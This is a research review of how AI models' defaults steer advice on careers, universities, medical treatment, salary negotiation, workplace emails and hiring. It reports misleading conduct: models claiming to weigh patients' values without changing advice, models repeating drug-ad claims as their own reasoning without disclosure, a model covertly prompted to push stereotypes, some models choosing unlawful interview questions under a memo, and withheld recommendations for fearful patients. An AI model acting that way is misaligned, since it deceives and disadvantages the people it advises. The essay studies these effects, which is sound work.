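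The researchers wrote four pairs of biographies of fictional undergraduates, changing only the name and pronouns within each pair. They then prompted two versions of Llama-3.3-70B. They instructed the neutral version to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills, and the biased version to favour stereotypically male jobs for men and female jobs for women, without admitting it. They counted a job as male or female if that sex made up more than 60% of its US workforce.

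When the model wrote career plans alone, the job matched the gender stereotype in 74.0% of essays under the biased prompt and 35.1% under the neutral one. Under the neutral prompt, the model treated men and women alike but favoured the kinds of work that men mostly do. It proposed a male-typed job for 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Combined with the 35.1% match rate, these figures imply that only about 3% of the women received a female-typed job. The researchers had balanced the biographies between independent achievement and cooperation with others, so the strengths they described don't obviously explain this.

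In the main experiment, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for one of the fictional graduates. They worked in a laboratory and were randomly assigned to use the biased model, the neutral model or no AI. The job matched the stereotype in 71.4% of essays written with the biased model, 39.0% with the neutral model and 45.0% without AI. With only about 40 students per group, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Students who used the biased model gave 70% of the fictional women a female-typed job, compared with 15% for students who used the neutral model.

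The wording changed as well. The researchers used a classifier to measure the share of sentences that described a person as independent and goal-directed rather than warm and cooperative. In essays about women, this share was 48% with the biased model, 64% with the neutral model and 63% without AI. Essays about men showed no significant difference. None of the 83 students who used either model reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

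Random assignment makes this good evidence that the biased prompt changed what the students wrote, but it is weaker evidence about what they valued. They may have adopted the model's suggestions to finish a course exercise without believing the suggestions were right for the graduate. They were also planning a stranger's career, and someone planning their own would know far more about what they wanted and have more reason to object. The bias was deliberate and strong, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much ordinary chatbots steer students.

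### When tailoring helps and when it lowers expectations

Shailya and colleagues criticise models for suggesting Western universities to students everywhere, whatever their background, and for suggesting less prestigious universities to poorer students. These criticisms are compatible if background should affect some parts of the advice but not others.

A low income is a good reason to discuss fees, living costs and scholarships, but not to leave out a university that the student could get into. A scholarship might make it affordable, and only the student can decide whether the remaining cost is worth it. A student can reject the suggestion "Stanford, if you can get funding", but if the list never mentions Stanford, they may take that as a judgment of their ability. *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens* (Revell, 2026) describes a planner that tracks financial aid, scholarships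 and fee waivers. Used well, this kind of tailoring keeps expensive options open.

Distance is harder to judge because some poor students want to stay near home and others want to leave. In the university audit, the accessibility score falls as distance from home increases, and much faster for poorer students. At 3,000 kilometres it is about 0.74 for a high-class student and 0.05 for a low-class one, regardless of fees or scholarships. A model that maximised this score would steer poor students towards universities near home, including those who want to leave. A low income alone doesn't establish that a student should stay nearby, unlike an explicit statement such as "I need to live with my parents".

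Models' college recommendations also vary with the user's race. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) lists the words that most distinguished the recommendations for each group. They included "hbcu" (a historically Black college or university) for Black users, "hispanic-serving" for Hispanic users, "stem-focused" and "practical" for Asian users, and "warm" and "beach" for White users. Many Black students may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges. But tailoring recommendations by race limits students if a Black student misses suggestions that a White student with the same grades would get, or if an Asian student who wants to study history gets a list of engineering schools.

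As with the two job offers, it matters whether the student stated the priority or the model inferred it from a group label. If the student hasn't stated one, the model could ask first, or show both the ambitious and the cheaper options with their costs. Ignoring background isn't neutral either, because a model that recommends Edinburgh to everyone gives little weight to distance and cost.

### What is known about real students' choices

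*Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (EAB, 2026) reports that 46% of the more than 5,000 US high school students surveyed used AI in their college search, up from 26% a year earlier. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites market research in which 78.4% of candidates in China had used AI to look for universities or draft application plans.

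Students report that AI both widens and narrows their options. EAB, an education company, found that 18% had dropped a college from their list because of information from AI, while Education Week (2026) reported that nearly half had discovered one through AI. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) quotes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant for his son. "Before, we only knew about universities near home," the driver said. He said chatbots had shown the family which universities across the country the boy's score could get him into.

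Students do not always trust the AI they use. Most US college students would not trust AI with personal or social decisions, according to a working paper covered in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026).

None of this evidence measures the effect of AI advice on students' choices. Students who dropped a college after consulting a chatbot might have dropped it anyway, and the surveys do not show whether the advice changed what they wanted or only what they knew. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned real applicants different AI advice and then recorded where they applied or enrolled.

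Such an experiment would also need to look beyond individual students. In CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026), Chinese education experts warned that reliance on AI could produce a surge of similar applications. A list that suits each student could still leave them worse off if thousands of others with the same score receive it and compete for the same places.

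## Whose values decide a model's medical recommendation?

In shared decision-making, an established practice in medicine, the doctor contributes the clinical evidence, the patient contributes their values and preferences, and they choose a treatment together. A doctor may ask a language model for a recommendation during the consultation, or a patient may ask one at home beforehand. In either case, the model has to weigh benefits against risks, and it may weigh them differently than the patient would.

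*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) divides a medical decision into probabilities (how likely each outcome is) and utilities (how much each outcome is worth to somebody). Its example is a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about nine in ten boys his age, with no known medical cause. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects and perhaps no extra height. The boy might think a possible 2 centimetres worth it, while his doctor or insurer might not, even if they all agreed on every probability.

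GPT-4 gave different weight to the risks and benefits depending on whether Yu and colleagues told it to act as a boy's doctor, insurer or parents. Without an assigned role, it would still make a recommendation, and that default reflects its training.

### A label for the values in a model

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors, led a proposal to disclose these defaults, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Each clinical AI system would carry a "Values In the Model" label, like the nutrition label on food. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a trade-press summary of the proposal, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each procedure recommends a scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting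 and physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, but they serve different priorities.

To fill in the label, testers would give a large set of difficult cases to clinicians, patients, insurers and others, and then to the model. The label could show that a model's answers usually match those of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients. Developers would also have to disclose any viewpoint they had deliberately built in. The label would separate values about money and resources from values about the care of an individual patient.

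Some of these cases have no agreed answer. In one, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to tube-feed her against her will. Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. A hospital can use a label to see which values a model tends to favor, but not to judge the model's answer wrong in a case like this.

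Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to measure such leanings with a questionnaire. In *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, they gave four models from 2023 a 57-item survey of human values, then four dilemmas from primary care. The models rated power and tradition as less important than people in an international sample did, and their choices in the dilemmas broadly matched those ratings. Four dilemmas are too few to show that a survey score predicts medical advice, so there is reason to test the advice directly, as the label would.

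A useful label would have to report both how a model leans by default and how far the patient's own words can shift its recommendation. A model that leans towards intensive treatment but changes its recommendation when the patient objects may serve that patient better than a moderate model whose recommendation never changes.

### What models recommend before the patient says anything

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tried to measure both. He built two short cases from the notes of health workers caring for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu told four models that they were assisting a physician, and asked each to make a recommendation and rate how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5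 (most aggressive).

A model's default value orientation is its average score when the prompt states no patient preferences. Basu calculated one average for aggressiveness and another for risk. GPT-5.2 had the highest default for aggressiveness, at 3.5, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 3.0 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro at 2.0. GPT-5.2 gave its chest discomfort recommendation a 4 and its cancer recommendation a 3. Each of the other three models gave its two recommendations the same score.

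Basu reads these differences as "implicit value commitments", but they could also come from different estimates of the facts. If GPT-5.2 gave a higher probability that the chest discomfort came from the heart, it would recommend more tests or treatment even with the same attitude to risk as Claude. In Yu and colleagues' terms, the aggressiveness score combines probabilities and utilities in a single number, so it can't be used to separate them.

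*Directional AI Advice* (2026) also finds a default in real conversations between patients and a chatbot, using GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot said about medicines and tests. The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually raised these subjects. When it discussed diagnostic testing, it recommended testing without reservation in 94.5% of cases, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. More caution about medicines is reasonable, because they have side effects and people can harm themselves by taking the wrong ones. But tests cost money and can raise false alarms, and some patients would rather wait. When the chatbot recommends a test without reservation, it gives those patients no sign that they could.

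The treatments a model mentions can also act as a default. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 35,055 open-ended answers about mental health cases from 41 models. For the typical case, the most common form of psychotherapy appeared in 84% of answers, and only seven forms appeared in at least 5%. That form may appear so often because it has the best evidence, but a patient who would prefer another suitable therapy may not find it by asking a different company's model.

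### What changes when the patient states a preference

To measure how much patients' stated preferences change a model's recommendations, Basu added a one-sentence statement to each case. He wrote 12 statements, two opposing ones for each of six kinds of preference: autonomy, quality or length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural or conventional treatment. In one pair, the first patient says, "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and the second wants to live as long as possible even if the side effects are severe. He also included a version with no stated preference and tested all 13 versions of two cases on four models, for a total of 104 trials.

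The value sensitivity index is the size of the change in the aggressiveness score, up or down, when the statement is added, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. If a model's score falls from 3 to 2 after a patient asks for the safest option, the index is 1/4, or 0.25.

Directional concordance measures whether the recommendation changes in the predicted direction. Basu predicted a direction for eight of the statements. For instance, a patient who asks for the safest option should get a less aggressive recommendation, and one who accepts higher risks should get a more aggressive one. He predicted no direction for autonomy or treatment burden, which should instead affect the number of options or the complexity of the plan. The table converts his indices back into points on the 1-to-5 scale.

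| Model | Default score | Sensitivity index | Average change in points | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Basu describes these changes as "3% to 7%" of the maximum possible shift, but by his own indices they are about 13% (0.5 points out of 4) to 27% (1.1 points out of 4). The lower figures seem to come from dividing by 4 twice.

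All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial where the patient stated any. Basu contrasts this with the modest changes in their recommendations and warns that a model can reassure people that it has considered their values without materially changing its advice. A patient could easily be misled by a phrase like "Because quality of life matters most to you," which sounds like tailored advice even when every patient gets the same recommendation.

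However, his experiment is weak evidence that this happens. He instructed the models to integrate any stated preferences explicitly into their reasoning, and the models recorded the acknowledgement themselves in a true-or-false field. A score of 100% therefore shows little more than that they followed instructions.

It is also unclear how far the recommendations should have moved. A four-point change would span the whole scale, which few single sentences could justify. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, so its index for a patient who wants less treatment can't exceed 0.25. Basu's appendix shows that Claude missed two predictions and Gemini three, each time because the score didn't change. Four of those five misses involved patients who wanted something cheaper, gentler or more natural from a model that was already recommending little treatment. GPT-5.2's results are harder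 to excuse because they imply that its recommendation moved in the wrong direction for one statement.

The average index also includes the four statements for which Basu predicted no direction. Excluding them raises the published averages slightly, to between about 0.17 and 0.30, calculated from the figures in his appendix.

In Basu's regression, a wish to live as long as possible raised the score by about 1.4 points compared with no stated preference, while a request for lower-cost options reduced it by only about 0.25. The models may have given little weight to cost, which would matter to patients with low incomes. Alternatively, they could have recommended cheaper drugs that were just as aggressive a treatment, a change this score doesn't measure.

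Basu then tested six prompt changes on GPT-5.2 with the chest discomfort case. Making the model score each treatment option against several criteria, or state its default leanings first, raised the number of correct directions from four to five out of eight. Making it list the patient's values before recommending anything slightly lowered its sensitivity. None of these differences was statistically significant.

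The study used only two cases and ran each prompt once, which is too little data to rank the models. The models also scored how aggressive their own recommendations were, and no clinician checked the scores. DeepSeek may have changed its treatments more than Gemini did, or it may just have used more of the scale. Basu presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger version with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians.

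### A frightened patient and a brain aneurysm

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used many more cases and classified the treatments themselves. They studied unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may burst. Doctors can monitor an aneurysm, fill it with coils through a tube threaded along a blood vessel, or open the skull and clip it. Treatment also carries risks, so the decision is often close.

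The researchers took 67 aneurysm cases from 2025 in which a team of specialists at a Melbourne hospital service had already decided what to do. They wrote four versions of each case with identical clinical facts: a clinician's summary, a neutral account by the patient, and two patient accounts that added a fear, one of treatment and one of leaving the aneurysm alone. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each version five times, and the researchers kept each model's majority answer. The table tallies the 804 results.

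| Who answered, and which version | Watch | Coil | Clip | No firm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist team | 49 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini, clinician's summary | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini, neutral patient | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini, afraid of treatment | 42 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini, afraid of no treatment | 41 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude, clinician's summary | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude, neutral patient | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
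| Claude, afraid of treatment | 39 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude, afraid of no treatment | 41 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, clinician's summary | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, neutral patient | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, afraid of treatment | 37 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, afraid of no treatment | 35 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

Switching from the clinician's summary to the neutral patient reduced recommendations to clip from 43 to 18 across the three models. Gemini moved six cases from clipping to coiling and ChatGPT moved seven, and neither moved any from coiling to clipping. The patient in this version had expressed no fear and no preference. The recommendations seem to reflect an assumption that a patient would rather avoid open surgery. Many would, but others might accept it for a more durable repair.

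The patient's fear of treatment mainly affected Claude's answers. Claude gave no firm answer in 13 cases when the patient was afraid, compared with four when the patient was neutral and none when it was given the clinician's summary. It stopped recommending treatment in ten cases but did not recommend watching the aneurysm more often. A patient who fears an operation may want to avoid it or may want help going through with it. Giving no firm answer could be sensible if the model then asks which is true. If it doesn't ask, the patient doesn't get a recommendation that a clinician asking about the same aneurysm would have received.

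ChatGPT almost always gave a definite recommendation, and in every version it recommended treatment more often than the specialists did. When the patient was afraid of treatment, it recommended treatment in 29 of the 67 cases, the same number as when the patient was neutral. The specialists had chosen treatment in 18.

Between 78% and 97% of firm recommendations stayed the same from one version to the next. Fear moved the recommendation away from the specialists' decision 18 times and towards it 10 times. Narayan and colleagues call the moves away clinically harmful, but a split of 18 to 10 could easily arise by chance. Moving away from the specialists' decision is also not necessarily an error, because a patient's fear can be a legitimate reason to choose differently when the decision is this close.

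The tone of the replies changed too. Gemini opened with empathy in 85% of replies to patients afraid of leaving the aneurysm alone, compared with 40% for those afraid of treatment. Its replies to the first group also contained the most markers of confidence and some of the fewest expressions of doubt in the study, although the medical uncertainty was the same for every patient.

### The same odds, worded as a gain or a loss

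A patient's fear and stated preferences give a model information about the patient, so some change in its advice may be right. But rewording a probability adds no medical information, because a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond the same way when the same odds are described as a gain or as a loss. They wrote 240 scenarios, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In each, someone was considering a step with an uncertain result, such as starting a treatment or accepting a career opportunity. They wrote versions of every scenario with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good result, and worded each chance as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, and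 rated the risk from 1 to 5.

The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change, in 1,301 of 2,153 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681 cases, "yes" became "uncertain". Loss wording made the models more reluctant, usually by one step. For example, a model might advise against a treatment when a patient writes "a 40% chance it won't work", but answer "uncertain" when the patient writes "a 60% chance it will work".

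Three raters compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They rated the answers produced by loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

People's wording is a poor guide to what they want, because they often repeat the form in which a doctor or a leaflet gave them the number. Still, someone who writes about failure may be more worried than someone who writes about success, and a model could reasonably take that into account. The models also rated the same risk 0.29 points higher, on average, when it was worded as a loss.

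The 32.4% figure covers all four subjects, not just medical advice, and the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, changed its answer in 63% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23% and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22%.

Other research suggests that reasoning before answering removes the effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes a study by Ge and colleagues of 20 models making risky choices, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason before they answer, each changed their advice in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

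The difference between the tasks may explain this. Ge and colleagues asked for choices between risky prospects, where working through the numbers can show that two descriptions match. Zhang and colleagues asked for advice about one course of action and allowed "uncertain" as an answer, and 98% of the changes they found involved that answer. Reasoning may keep a model from contradicting itself outright while wording still affects when it gives a definite answer.

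Chandramouli and Gernand's own experiment shows how large the framing effect can be when models answer without reasoning. They gave six models problems like that of the 600 lives and asked for a one-letter answer. Depending on the model, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under loss wording. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, the gap was 50 points. When the models could first read two short cards of further information, the gap shrank in all six. With four cards, it fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, larger than with no cards. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so the smaller gaps partly reflect a push towards the safe option.

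A simpler remedy is to put the probability into a standard form before the model gives its advice. In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. This removes one source of inconsistency, but whoever designs the standard form still decides what it emphasises.

In *Accountability for large language models in health care*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that when a model helps patients understand a treatment before they consent to it, the way it orders the information determines what seems relevant, and that clinicians have traditionally been accountable for that choice. They want hospitals to tell patients that AI is shaping the information and to name in advance who is responsible if the framing contributes to a poor decision.

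### A drug advertisement in the prompt

Outside parties can also influence a recommendation. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested this with drug advertisements and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. Some prompts contained only the case, while others had a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs immediately before it.

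*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, a Swiss physician's summary of the paper (Jeannot, 2026), reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, the figure rose from 0% to 100%. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, but no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models.

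The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among medically acceptable drugs, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. When several drugs are acceptable, the patient's own preferences ought to decide. A patient might care most about side effects, price or how often they have to take a pill. The advertisements contained no information about which of these mattered to the patient, but they still changed which drug the model recommended.

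The reasons the models gave also changed. When models explained their choice in their own words, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, while other answers repeated 19.4%. Only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement, with rates ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most readers would therefore have seen the company's selling points presented as the model's medical reasoning.

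The researchers put the advertisement into the text the model processed, so the results don't show that advertising on a chatbot's website would have the same effect. An advertisement that appears only on the screen could not sway the model in this way. Each test used one advertisement and one question, and the researchers did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected doctors' prescriptions or patients' decisions.

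## What priorities do models set for people at work?

A job candidate can ask for more money, shares in the company, remote work or longer parental leave, but few employers will grant everything, so the candidate has to decide what to press for based on what they value. A model that helps someone prepare for this conversation suggests a salary to ask for, which terms to raise and how important each one is. In doing so, it sets priorities for a user who may not have stated any.

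*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether models set different priorities for women and men, using two audit studies with 86,000 queries in total.

Study 1 used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, based on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI coaching tool in university courses. In each request, the candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The researchers deliberately included little else about the candidates, to leave the recommendations open to the models.

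Someone who opens with "I'm a woman" might be hinting that gender matters to the question, so Study 2 signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. The researchers sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 negotiable terms drawn from the answers in Study 1. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for this study.

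### Lower salary targets for women

In Study 1, the models recommended an average of $2,408 more for men than for women, and men received the higher figure in all six combinations of age and occupation. In Study 2, all four models recommended more for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

Born and colleagues stress the gap's consistent direction rather than its average size, because the average depends heavily on which models are included and how much weight each one gets. The average gap in Study 2 was $5,820. Since each model answered the same number of queries, removing Claude would reduce the average to about $2,500. Neither figure describes what a typical user would see. The recommendations for men and women overlapped substantially, with gaps of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. A woman reading a single answer could not tell that a man with the same experience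 would probably have received a higher figure.

Older models showed similar gaps. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) asked four models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver, varying the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The recommendations differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%). The study then combined the labels with the highest average recommendations into one applicant and those with the lowest into another. The models recommended significantly higher salaries to the "male Asian expatriate" than to the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

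Few people would mention their sex or origin when asking about pay. But as Sorokovikova and colleagues point out, an assistant with memory of earlier conversations may already have these details. Its advice could then depend on them even if the user's question doesn't mention them.

### Two agendas for the same job

In Study 1, advice to women and advice to men mentioned common terms such as retirement and health benefits about equally often, but differed on less standard ones. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options or other equity.

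These percentages show how unevenly the models distributed a suggestion between women and men, but not how often they made it. The 80% figure means that women received 80% of the answers that suggested asking for childcare support. If the suggestion came up in 80 answers to women and 20 answers to men, the figure would be 80%, even though only 80 of about 3,000 answers to women included it.

The ranking task in Study 2 avoids this problem because every answer had to rank all 25 terms. Born and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for another. Here, a ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank a term higher for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

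If a term has a 50% chance of making the top ten for a man, an odds ratio of 2.32 means the odds for a woman are 2.32 to 1, or a chance of about 70% (2.32/3.32). The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each term.

| Term | Odds ratio, women to men | Chance for a woman if a man's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
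| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. These 24 differences are not independent, because moving remote work up a fixed list pushes other terms down. Equity may rank lower for women partly because the caregiving terms rank higher. Real negotiations can involve a similar trade-off, since someone who spends the conversation on remote work may never get to equity.

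### Breadwinners and caregivers

To check whether the two agendas matched traditional family roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate each term from -10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a main caregiver). The researchers then compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women.

The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was -0.71, where -1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites and 0 would mean they were unrelated. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.86 to -0.45), but the pattern appeared in all four models.

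The correlation shows that the agendas resemble a stereotype, but not how the models produced them. Born and colleagues suggest that the models may favour whatever they predict a user of that gender would approve of, but acknowledge that their study design can't establish this. The cause could also be the training text, later training or how the models generate answers.

Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests. A model might therefore rate a woman highly as a candidate and still advise her to ask for less money and more flexibility, so a general bias against women would be a poor explanation for that advice. Models also suggest different fields of study to men and women, so the difference in advice is not limited to negotiation.

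### Could the advice simply fit what people want?

Women may, on average, care more than men about flexible work. If so, a model that knows only a candidate's gender could be making a reasonable guess when it mentions remote work to women, and many of them might be glad to hear about it.

Born and colleagues answer that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also argue that current preferences partly reflect workplace norms and expectations about who will look after children. They cite a working paper by Jalal (2026), in which the gap between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. A model that lists flexible hours first without mentioning this cost may reinforce a preference that the user would reconsider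 if they knew about it.

A model that guessed priorities from gender would also be wrong about many individuals. If 60% of women and 40% of men cared most about flexibility, it would be wrong about 40% of each group. The father of a newborn might never think to ask for parental leave, and a woman without children might use up her bargaining power on benefits she doesn't need.

The argument from preferences is even weaker for salary. A woman might accept less pay in return for remote work, but that choice is hers, and a model that suggests a lower opening target makes it for her before she has received any offer. The lower figure might also reflect a prediction that employers will offer women less. That prediction could be useful to her, but only if the answer explains it.

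As with university recommendations, treating everyone equally would still involve a value judgment. If the models gave everyone the agenda they now give men, the advice would still put equity and advancement ahead of time with family. Born and colleagues did not test how much the gap would shrink if candidates stated their priorities, but in the school counselling audit, bias shrank when the models had more information about the student.

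No candidates received this advice. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get, which makes it plausible that the advice would affect candidates too. But they say that confirming this would require studying how people respond.

### Warm and formal by default

People also use models to write requests, refusals and complaints. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which the player, as a human resources (HR) officer, must resolve five awkward situations by email. In one, the officer must refuse a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. In another, the officer must persuade a new father, hired on the promise of remote work, to return to the office. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email achieved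 its goal.

The researchers analysed more than 600 emails written by people, by models, or by people and then rewritten by a model, and had another model rate their empathy and formality. The models' emails were mostly both formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. Rewriting pulled people's emails towards the models' style, and changed the curt ones most. One player had told two feuding colleagues, "if you two don't work together, you're both fired." The rewritten version opened warmly and expressed appreciation. The researchers compared the tone ratings with human ratings for only four emails, so small differences in tone mean little, but this contrast is large.

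As a judge, GPT-4o passed 23.5% of people's emails, compared with 48% of Qwen 3's and 54% of Kimi K2's. Three other model judges also preferred the strongest models' emails to people's. GPT-4o passed only 22% of its own emails, so the judges were not simply favoring their own writing. Length explains some of the models' advantage. When the researchers held the models to human lengths, the pass rates fell to 14% for Qwen 3 and 30% for Kimi K2. But the human pass rate was also lower in that comparison, at 6%, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage remained.

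The human emails are also a weak benchmark for professional writing because the people who wrote them were playing a game, with no job at stake. Some sent jokes or insults, especially after failing repeatedly.

This style spreads a norm of staying warm and polished, even when refusing a request or delivering bad news. That is often good advice, but it doesn't serve everyone equally. In the return-to-office scenario, an email passed if the father agreed in writing to come in at least three days a week. Under the judge's instructions, what the father actually thought did not matter. Warmth helped the employer win a concession in that case. An employee with a serious grievance may need to sound angry, because a softened complaint is easier to ignore.

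Users may also struggle to get a blunt email when they want one. Nguyen and colleagues told a smaller Qwen model to rewrite emails so they scored 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. The model failed until the researchers gave it examples written by people.

More capable model judges also agreed more with one another. Agreement among the most capable reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker judges rated emails highly when they consoled the engineer by mentioning his higher salary, while stronger ones judged this condescending or risky. Nguyen and colleagues call this preference for subtlety "emergent tact". However, they wrote the definitions of tact themselves, and tact explained the disagreements less well in two of the five scenarios. If models come to read and filter workplace email as well as write it, employees will have a reason to adopt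 the style that models rate highly.

Warmth can also displace practical help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply might tell them to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but never mention applying for unemployment benefits. To detect such replies, raters mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and judged whether a useful answer remained. In scenarios with a practical obstacle, such as a missed deadline, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 37.7% across 18 models and was generally lower for more capable ones, so a warm style doesn't have to displace practical help. Some models made the opposite mistake, offering solutions to people who wanted only support, in up to 41.9% of cases.

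### When a company memo sets the priorities

Employers use models too, and the instructions they write can change what a model prioritizes. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) gave 18 models the role of a hiring manager and asked each to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. The researchers had classified 50 as unlawful under US federal employment law, including "Are you pregnant?" and "What are your childcare arrangements?" Nine US attorneys reviewed the bank, and 86.7% of their ratings of the unlawful questions agreed with that classification. The models in this test were helping an employer screen candidates rather than advising a worker.

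The researchers measured violations with the Illegal Selection Rate, the share of a model's selected questions that are unlawful. A model that selects 25 questions, two of them unlawful, has a rate of 8%. Choosing at random would give a rate of about 25%.

When given only information about the job, no model had a rate above 6.6%. The researchers then added a memo citing a company policy that required interviewers to assess areas such as candidates' health, family obligations and availability on religious holidays. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% with a list of job duties to 63.4% with the memo, or about 16 of its 25 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about zero. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so the results may differ with it on.

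The memo also affected people. HR professionals who saw only the job duties had an average rate of 1.20%, while a separate group who also saw the memo averaged 11.63%, or about three questions out of 25. Nine of the 18 models did worse than the group that saw the memo. The two groups had only 41 and 36 people, respectively, after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

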